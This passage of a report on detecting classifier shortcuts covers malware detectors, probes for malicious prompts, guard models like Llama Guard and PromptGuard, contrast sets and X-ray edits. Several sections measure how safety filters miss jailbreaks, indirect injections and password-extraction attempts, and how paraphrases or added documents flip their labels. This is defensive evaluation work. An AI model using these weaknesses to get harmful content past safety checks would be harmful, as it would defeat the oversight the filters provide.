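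These drops are larger than developers should generally expect, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets where performance fell substantially. They also list realistic shifts that did little harm, including street scenes from new locations for self-driving cars and Yelp reviews from new users.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A developer with only one source can still divide the data by date, training on older examples and testing on newer ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, did this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. They tested two published research classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid:

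| Test | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware often comes in families of close variants. With random folds, the training data will probably include a member of the same family as almost every malicious app in the test set. In real use, new families keep appearing, so some of the drop comes from new kinds of malware and would occur even if the classifiers used no shortcuts.

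Dates can also create a shortcut. If the malware in a dataset is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can separate them by the version of Android's built-in functions they use. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require that all training apps be older than all test apps, that harmless and malicious apps come from the same period, and that the test set contain a realistic share of malware.

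The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. When 90 percent of the training and test apps were malicious, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.96 even with the split by date. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test.

Following these rules does not remove other shortcuts. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that followed the rules and covered the same years. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one dataset, in which nearly all the harmless apps came from Google Play and most of the malware came from a separate malware collection.

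The researchers measured the effect of such a mismatch by building datasets in which harmless apps and malware came from different markets. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.94 when the test data paired markets and labels the same way. When the researchers swapped the markets, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08. Splitting by date would not have exposed this shortcut, because the markets would have matched the labels in both older and newer apps.

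The choice of year also affects the result. A detector called MalScan scored 0.42 when Chow and colleagues trained it on apps from 2015 and tested it on 2016, but 0.83 when they trained it on 2017 and tested it on 2018. They recommend repeating the test over several periods and reporting the average and the spread.

Newer collections show the same decline over time. *LAMDA* (2025) found it across more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* (2026) found it in detectors that combine several kinds of information about an app. Regular retraining may not be enough, because *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, reports that even retrained classifiers can be inconsistent over time.

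### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

The filters for malicious prompts at the start of this report come from a leave-one-source-out study by Fomin, who works at the security firm Zenity. They were research probes on the activations of four open language models. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 percent of them malicious. He merged two very similar datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

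The AUC was above 0.99 for all four models with random folds, but 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower with whole datasets held out. It fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, and to 0.829 for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B.

Six datasets came with their own test prompts, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a familiar dataset with accuracy when the probe had never seen that dataset. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

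| Dataset | Dataset used in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron (office email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. But the gaps range from about 1 to 25 points, and a developer could not have predicted from the first column which datasets would have the large drops. Mosscap, for example, had the highest score in that column and one of the largest drops. Enron contains only harmless email, so its result means a probe trained without it wrongly flagged about 17 percent of ordinary office messages.

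Detection rates also varied widely between similar attacks and between models. The probe detected 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench. For InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the detection rate was 98.9 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

The probes could use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut. Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to determine the label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

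Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. On five datasets with a substantial share of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out.

### Comparison with released guard models

Fomin also tested guard models that developers can already use in products, including Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3. To make the comparison fair, he adjusted the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as each guard model:

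| Attacks detected | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, also 0.4% false positives | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, also 3.0% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that use devices such as role play to get around a model's safety training. No system was best at everything. PromptGuard 2 beat the probe on three of the four attack types, and the probe beat Llama Guard 3 on three of the four. Llama Guard 3 did far better than the probe on harmful requests in conversation, which it was designed for.

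Two other products made opposite mistakes. A detector from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2 percent of harmless prompts, but it caught none of the harmful requests and only 8 percent of the indirect injections. A detector from Deepset caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4 percent of harmless prompts.

These figures show how the products performed on this collection, but they are not leave-one-source-out results. Fomin could keep a dataset out of his own probe's training data but not the guard models', which may have included some of the same public prompts.

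### Which features depend on one dataset?

Researchers can also hold out sources to look for shortcuts inside a classifier. Fomin did this using sparse autoencoders, networks that turn a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, such as role play or email formatting. A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight.

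If a feature matters only because of one dataset, its weight should shrink when that dataset is missing from the training data. Fomin measures this with the feature's retention:

r = the smallest value, over all held-out sources, of (weight without that source ÷ weight with all sources).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.40 in the full classifier, 0.38 without source A, and 0.05 without source B. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95 and 0.125. The feature's retention r is the smaller ratio, 0.125, so almost all of its weight depends on source B. If the weight changes sign when a source is held out, the retention is negative. (This r is unrelated to the correlation r in Li's model.)

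Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44 percent) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14 percent with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56 percent with a cutoff of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful. One of them kept only 3 percent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

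A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut in the sense of this report. For example, nearly all the password-extraction attacks are in Mosscap, so a feature that recognises requests for a secret password would probably lose much of its weight without that dataset, even though it is relevant to what "malicious" means. Of the datasets Fomin mentions, Mosscap accounted for the most low-retention features. A feature can also lose weight because the classifier relies instead on another feature that carries the same information.

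Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin suggests that other features made up for the deleted ones. He does not claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the performance gap between random folds and held-out datasets.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the classifiers rely less on the dataset. All but the last used Llama-3.1-8B:

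| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier so that a second network can't recognise the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
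| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features in Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information that the classifier needs. The remedy raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

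This is understandable, since a dataset of attacks hidden in emails differs from other datasets partly in the attacks themselves. Fomin did not try every setting, so one of these methods might still help if tuned better.

### Pooled scores and sources with one class

An AUC compares positive examples with negative ones, so it is undefined for a source with only one class. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes this problem for folds without positive examples. For such a source, the developer can only report the detection rate or the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

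Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets and calculated one AUC. But the scores came from 17 different classifiers, whose scales may not match. Suppose two classifiers each score four prompts:

| Classifier | Malicious prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on source A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Tested on source B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Both pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

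Each classifier ranks its own prompts perfectly. After pooling, the malicious prompts from source B score below the harmless ones from source A, so 4 of the 16 pairs are in the wrong order. Random folds have less of this problem because their classifiers train on nearly identical mixtures of data.

Fomin's score scales probably differed between datasets, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some to 0.73 on another. The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore reflect both worse ranking within datasets and scores that are not comparable between them. Inconsistent scales can also matter in practice, because a filter with a single threshold has to handle every kind of traffic.

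Pooling can also lower an AUC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) point out in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that holding out a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives in the training data. Many classifiers give scores close to the average training label, so they score held-out positives slightly too low and held-out negatives slightly too high. On random data, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5.

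Austin and colleagues studied holding out single examples and small groups, but holding out a whole source that contains only one class should change the class balance of the training data even more. In Fomin's collection, holding out Mosscap leaves about 41 percent malicious prompts for training, while holding out Dolly, which is entirely harmless, leaves about 52 percent. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the effect of this change. Without that weighting, a developer could mistake the effect for a shortcut.

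### Shortcuts that the sources share

A held-out source can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. Li's two-feature model makes this easy to see. The core feature is right 77.5 percent of the time everywhere, and training selects the shortcut when its average correlation with the label is above 0.55. Suppose there are three equally large hospitals, with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3:

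| Hospital held out | Average correlation in training | Feature that training selects | Accuracy at the held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.3 | core feature | 77.5% |
| B (0.9) | 0.3 | core feature | 77.5% |
| C (−0.3) | 0.9 | shortcut | 35% |

The result for hospital C reveals the shortcut. But the average of 63.3 percent is too low as an estimate for a final classifier trained on all three hospitals, which would use the core feature and be right 77.5 percent of the time at each.

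Now suppose the correlation at C is also 0.9. The classifier learns the shortcut whichever hospital is held out, and its accuracy is 95 percent at each one. It would still fail at a fourth hospital where the correlation is reversed.

Real datasets do share shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out words from a passage. Models of this kind have known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words that also appear in the question.

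For each of five shortcuts, the researchers compared a model's accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut answers correctly with its accuracy on the rest. They ranked the models by how much they relied on the shortcuts, and then checked whether accuracy on other datasets gave a similar ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation:

| Dataset used for testing | Agreement with the shortcut ranking |
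|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were much worse at revealing shortcuts than the in-distribution test. The other three were slightly better, but this is less certain because ten models give only 45 pairs to rank, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 amounts to two or three pairs.

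Štefánik and colleagues also trained a model on each of the other datasets and found that all of them relied on at least some of the same shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD model when the shortcuts did not work. TriviaQA was still the best dataset for testing, so a dataset full of shortcuts can be a useful test, but SearchQA was one of the worst. The researchers suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were poor tests because their unusual formatting meant that scores mainly reflected how well a model coped with the format.

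A developer needs sources that differ in the cues a classifier might use, and should hold out closely related sources together. When Fomin held out both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on their harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. When only one was held out, the other had apparently served as a substitute.

Even a varied set of held-out sources covers only differences that arose by accident. A classifier that does well on all of them may still fail against an attacker who deliberately looks for its weaknesses, so resistance to attack requires separate tests.

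### What regulators ask for

US, Canadian and British regulators first published guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning in 2021. The principles recommend test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, including in the site where they were collected. They are not binding, but the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to take into account the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use. The EU has postponed this requirement until at least December 2027. Neither text prescribes a leave-one-source-out test.

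## Which edits to the input separate meaning from form?

A new hospital or dataset differs from the old ones in many ways, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't show which difference caused it. A developer can get a clearer answer by changing one property of an input and comparing the classifier's output before and after.

### Edits that should and should not change the label

An invariance test changes the form of an input but keeps its meaning, so the label should stay the same. A contrast test changes the meaning with as little change to the form as possible, so the label should change. Form here means anything in the input that isn't part of what the label means, such as the background of a photograph.

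The same kind of edit can preserve the correct label or change it, depending on where it is made. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and toolkit for testing text classifiers, and tried it on models that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not affect the label, but replacing it in only one of two duplicate questions should make them different. BERT was 91.1 percent accurate on this task's ordinary test. It failed 11.8 percent of the tests that changed the name in both questions and 35.1 percent of those that changed it in only one, by still labelling the questions as duplicates.

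A developer who ran only the invariance test would have missed the larger problem. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label passes every invariance test.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found a medical model close to this extreme. The researchers asked several models differently worded versions of the same questions about X-rays. On one dataset, LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of 1.5 percent, the lowest of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but 98.5 percent of its answers were consistent without relying on the image. MedGemma had a flip rate of 81.7 percent on the same dataset, and 9.1 percent of its answers were consistent without relying on the image. The two measures had a correlation of −0.89 across the ten combinations, partly because an answer that flips can't also count as consistent.

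Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image networks reacted too much to irrelevant changes and too little to many relevant ones. Correcting one of these faults can make the other worse. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to keep the same prediction after small changes to an image were more likely than ordinary networks to keep it when a change altered the correct label.

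### CheckList and contrast sets

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They edited tweets about airlines and counted how often each service failed:

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | same label | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name | same label | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
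| Add a negative sentence, such as "You are lame." | no more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The tests date from 2019, so the results don't describe the current services. The last row is a directional expectation test, which only requires that the score not move in the wrong direction. None of the three tests needs labelled data, because each compares two outputs of the same classifier.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples by hand, usually to change the correct label. For example, they made a negative film review positive partly by replacing "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with "creates a deep connection". An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

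They measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. Suppose there are two labels, and each original has one edited version whose correct label is the other one. A classifier that always gives both versions the same label gets exactly one example right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50 percent but its consistency is zero. Random guessing gives a consistency of 25 percent.

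The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model on each. On four of them, they also tested themselves, using people who had not written the edits:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
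| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on all four datasets, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the models' drop. This is least clear for Quoref, where people also lost almost seven points. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took about a week of work.

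Researchers now apply the same idea to safety. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one example, a picture shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the prompts ask whether one can stand "behind" or "beyond" it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained partly on harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, which have the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent.

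### Swapped backgrounds

One edit keeps the object in an image and replaces the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2 percent of the original photographs and 76.3 percent of those whose background was replaced with one from a random class. This drop of about 20 points overstates how much the network relied on the background, because cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. The researchers therefore made a control set with the same flaws, in which the new background came from a photograph of the same class. Accuracy on this set was 82.3 percent, so only the 6-point difference between the two edited sets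 measures the effect of a misleading background.

Another ResNet-50, trained only on photographs from the nine classes, scored almost the same on the originals, at 96.3 percent. It scored 89.9 percent with same-class backgrounds and 75.6 percent with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. It relied on the background more than twice as much as the other network, a difference that accuracy on the original photographs did not reveal.

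### An invented example with four groups

Suppose a developer tests a filter for malicious prompts on four groups of 100 prompts. The numbers are invented:

| | Attack-like form | Ordinary form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 99 flagged | 30 flagged |
| Harmless content | 75 flagged | 2 flagged |

Many benchmarks contain only harmful prompts in attack-like form and harmless prompts in ordinary form. The filter classifies 99 + 98 = 197 of 200 such prompts correctly, or 98.5 percent. For harmful prompts in ordinary form and harmless prompts in attack-like form, it classifies 30 + 25 = 55 of 200 correctly, or 27.5 percent.

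In the table, attack-like form raises the flag rate by an average of 71 points (69 for harmful content and 73 for harmless content). Harmful content raises it by an average of 26 points (24 in attack-like form and 28 in ordinary form).

The two averages add up to 97 points, the difference between the 99 and 2 percent that the benchmark measures. The benchmark doesn't measure how those points divide between content and form. If a better filter flagged 75 percent of the harmful prompts in ordinary form and 30 percent of the harmless ones in attack-like form, content would account for 71 points and form for 26. That filter would still score 98.5 percent on the benchmark, but it would correctly classify 72.5 percent of the prompts in the other two groups.

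Each row of the table corresponds to an invariance test and each column to a contrast test. If the developer made the harmful prompts in ordinary form by rewriting the attack-like ones, the filter's label changed in at least 69 of the 100 pairs. If the developer made the harmless prompts in attack-like form by editing the harmful ones, the filter labeled both prompts correctly in at most 25 of the 100 pairs. HANS and the cleaned prompts of Wang and colleagues also exposed shortcuts by adding groups that the ordinary test lacked.

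### Paraphrases and guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran an invariance test on how six openly available guard models judge a language model's responses. Each guard model scores a response from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be safe, and the label changes at 0.5. One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, although both sentences are refusals.

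The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The same model then paraphrased each response and rejected paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. A response counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got a different label:

| Guard model | Original scored 0 to 0.25 (unsafe) | Original scored 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) | Original scored 0.75 to 1 (safe) |
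|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

We should expect many flips in the ambiguous column. A score of 0.55 crosses the 0.5 threshold if it falls by just over 0.05, while a score of 0.90 has to fall by more than 0.40. More generally, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that when an edit flips any classifier's label, the winning class's lead before the edit was no larger than the change in its own score plus the largest change in any other class's score. A flip from a confident score therefore shows a much stronger reaction to wording than a flip from an ambiguous one.

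The high rates in the "unsafe" column may rest on very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many responses were in each group. The 35.71 percent for the smaller Granite model matches 5 flips out of 14, and the 53.12 percent for the smaller ShieldGemma matches 17 out of 32. If the count was 5 out of 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent.

The rates also depend on the number of paraphrases, because a response counts as flipped if any one of them changes the label. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 percent chance of flipping the label, a response with ten paraphrases would count as flipped 40 percent of the time. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies that make one edit per input.

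Grouping responses by score can also mislead. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident scores, divides each score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes about 0.69. No score crosses 0.5, so every label stays the same. Yet the flip rate in ShieldGemma 9B's ambiguous group fell from 50 to 3.2 percent, because responses with stable labels had moved into that group.

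### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then used paraphrases to train the guard models, without any human labels. For each set of paraphrases they calculated a target score t, and training reduced the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) ÷ n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n paraphrases.

The choice of target can change the label. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.54, so training towards it would push all five towards a "safe" score, although three had been labelled unsafe. The median, 0.40, would push them towards an "unsafe" score. The researchers' method converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are skewed. Here a few high scores stand apart from the rest, so it uses the 25th percentile, 0.25. When a few low scores stand apart, it uses the 75th percentile, and otherwise it uses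 about the 40th.

Training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips, but partly because it made the guard models label almost everything safe. Some models no longer scored any response below 0.25. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 1 point. Comparing methods by flip rate alone would have made this one look best.

The researchers' method cut the average flip rate from 36.1 to 14.9 percent. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six models, and the average across all six rose by about 1.6 percentage points (given in the paper as a relative increase of 2.5 percent). Both ShieldGemma models became more consistent but still labelled fewer than half of the responses correctly.

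The average flip rate gives each of the three groups equal weight, so it depends heavily on the "unsafe" group, which may be tiny. The paper also splits the responses into two groups at a threshold of 0.5. After training, flips became less common among responses labelled unsafe in all six models, but in five of the models they became more common among responses labelled safe. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the first rate fell from 59.1 to 50.0 percent and the second rose from 0.5 to 1.6 percent. Training changed some labels, so the groups did not contain the same responses before and after.

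The improvement only partly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips became less common for all six models among responses confidently classified as unsafe, but more common for three of them among responses confidently classified as safe.

### Harmless documents beside the prompt

Many language models look up documents and read them together with the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents affect guard models. The tests used three versions of Llama Guard and two general language models instructed to act as guards, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

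In one study, researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts. The guard models were supposed to judge only the user's request, so the passages should not have affected the label. On average, 10.9 percent of labels flipped, ranging from 3 percent to 24 percent for Llama Guard 4. About 72 percent of the flips were from right to wrong.

A flip rate alone can't show whether a classifier got worse, because some flips correct a mistake. On 1,569 harmless prompts, about 14 percent of labels flipped, but only a third of those flips went from right to wrong. The guards missed more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, so the passages seem to have pushed their judgements towards "safe". The effect resembles a shift in the decision threshold, though its size varied between prompts and models.

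Adding the passages to the prompt also flipped 8.4 percent of the guards' labels for responses to the harmful prompts, even though the responses stayed the same. The shift towards "safe" was less clear here. The researchers checked 200 flips by hand, for responses to both harmful and harmless prompts, and 46.5 percent went from safe to unsafe.

Adding a single passage changed many labels, and adding more had little further effect. Randomly chosen passages caused flips too. Two simple remedies did not solve the problem. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced its flip rate by only about 0.5 points for prompts and 1.5 for responses. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining prompt flips changed a correct label to a wrong one.

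### Adding a disease to an X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits chest X-rays. It adds random noise to a real X-ray and then removes the noise in steps, guided by a short text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The result should show the same patient with the new finding. The researchers tested adding findings but not removing them.

A single such edit serves as both a contrast test and an invariance test. If the program adds fluid to the lungs (edema), a classifier's score for edema should rise, while its score for an unrelated condition such as a hernia should stay about the same.

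A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images and judged 93 percent of them realistic. For six of eight conditions, the requested finding was visible in 89 to 99 percent of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the later experiments because the program added them less reliably.

They then tested four publicly available models on X-rays with no findings, before and after adding a finding. In all four, adding one condition changed the scores for all the others. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, so patients who look generally sicker get higher scores for everything.

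Some of these increases may be correct. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 percent of the images where the program had been told to add something else, and in 92 percent of the images with added edema. A higher score for an enlarged heart is therefore often justified, but this does not explain a higher score for a hernia.

Traces of the editing could also have contributed to the result, because the study compared untouched originals with edited images. Passing the originals through the same program without adding a disease would have been a control, like the same-class backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues used.

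Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images:

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
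| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the gains were smaller on PadChest, which comes from a Spanish hospital that supplied no training images. The two models also used different selections of the NIH images, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole difference.

The new model reacted much less to unrelated findings, but it learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edit had added exactly one disease, so the model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

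### When the edit is at fault

A paraphrase may change the meaning of the original. In one example from Pinneri and Louizos, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Authorised people can still enter under the second instruction, so a different score isn't necessarily a mistake.

The researchers checked their automatic judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the standard setting, 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning to count as equivalent. Requiring much higher confidence raised this to 92 percent, but the judge then accepted fewer than 7 percent of the equivalent pairs. Its acceptances were probably more reliable on the actual paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the pairs in this check were equivalent, and a model asked to rephrase a sentence should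 produce an equivalent one more often than that.

Paraphrases that people have written or checked are more reliable evidence. Pinneri and Louizos also used a small set of hand-written refusals. LLaMA Guard 8B gave one of them, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?", an average safety score of 0.96. But after at least one prompt, that refusal scored 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, so bad paraphrasing can't explain all of the instability.

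Image generators can introduce new shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues did not use a neural network to fill the gap left by a removed object, because it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and put an insect back. Cooke and colleagues warn that their edits may contain changes that human readers can't see but a classifier can detect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard an edited image if the edit failed, substantially changed other content or left obvious marks, which removes visible errors but not subtle ones.

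### Shortcuts that nobody thinks of

To run an invariance test, a developer has to suspect a particular cue and change it. Contrast tests avoid this problem because they require knowing what the label means, but not which shortcut the classifier uses. Gardner and colleagues recommend small edits because they leave most of the original's misleading cues in place, so a classifier that relies on those cues will give the edited version the old label. But experts still choose which aspects of the meaning to change, and the words they substitute can become a new cue.

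Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the classifier is wrong near that example, but success doesn't show that it is right about every similar input.

A systematic list can help testers think of more cases. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, CheckList, has testers go through abilities such as handling negation, names and the order of events. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also used it to find new bugs, although they had already tested the model extensively.

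Such a list works best for text, where testers can read the input and guess what might matter. Probably no one would have thought to change byte 49 in the VPN recordings before the decision tree revealed it.

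## Does a good average on new data rule out a shortcut?

Developers can test on a large, varied set of new data without having to guess the shortcut, but good average accuracy there doesn't rule out a shortcut that matters. Although comparisons of thousands of image classifiers seemed to suggest that it did, later work found that such averages can hide large groups of images on which the supposedly better classifiers do worse.

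### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and again on data from a different one, then plotted the two numbers against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit:

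| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | a later recreation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | a later recreation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

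The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse, which turns a share back into a value of z. The relation is then

accuracy on new data = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b),

where a and b are constants for each pair of datasets. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 90 percent in-distribution accuracy would score 78.3 percent on the new data, and one with 95 percent would score 87.4 percent. All models lose accuracy, but an improvement on familiar data carries over.

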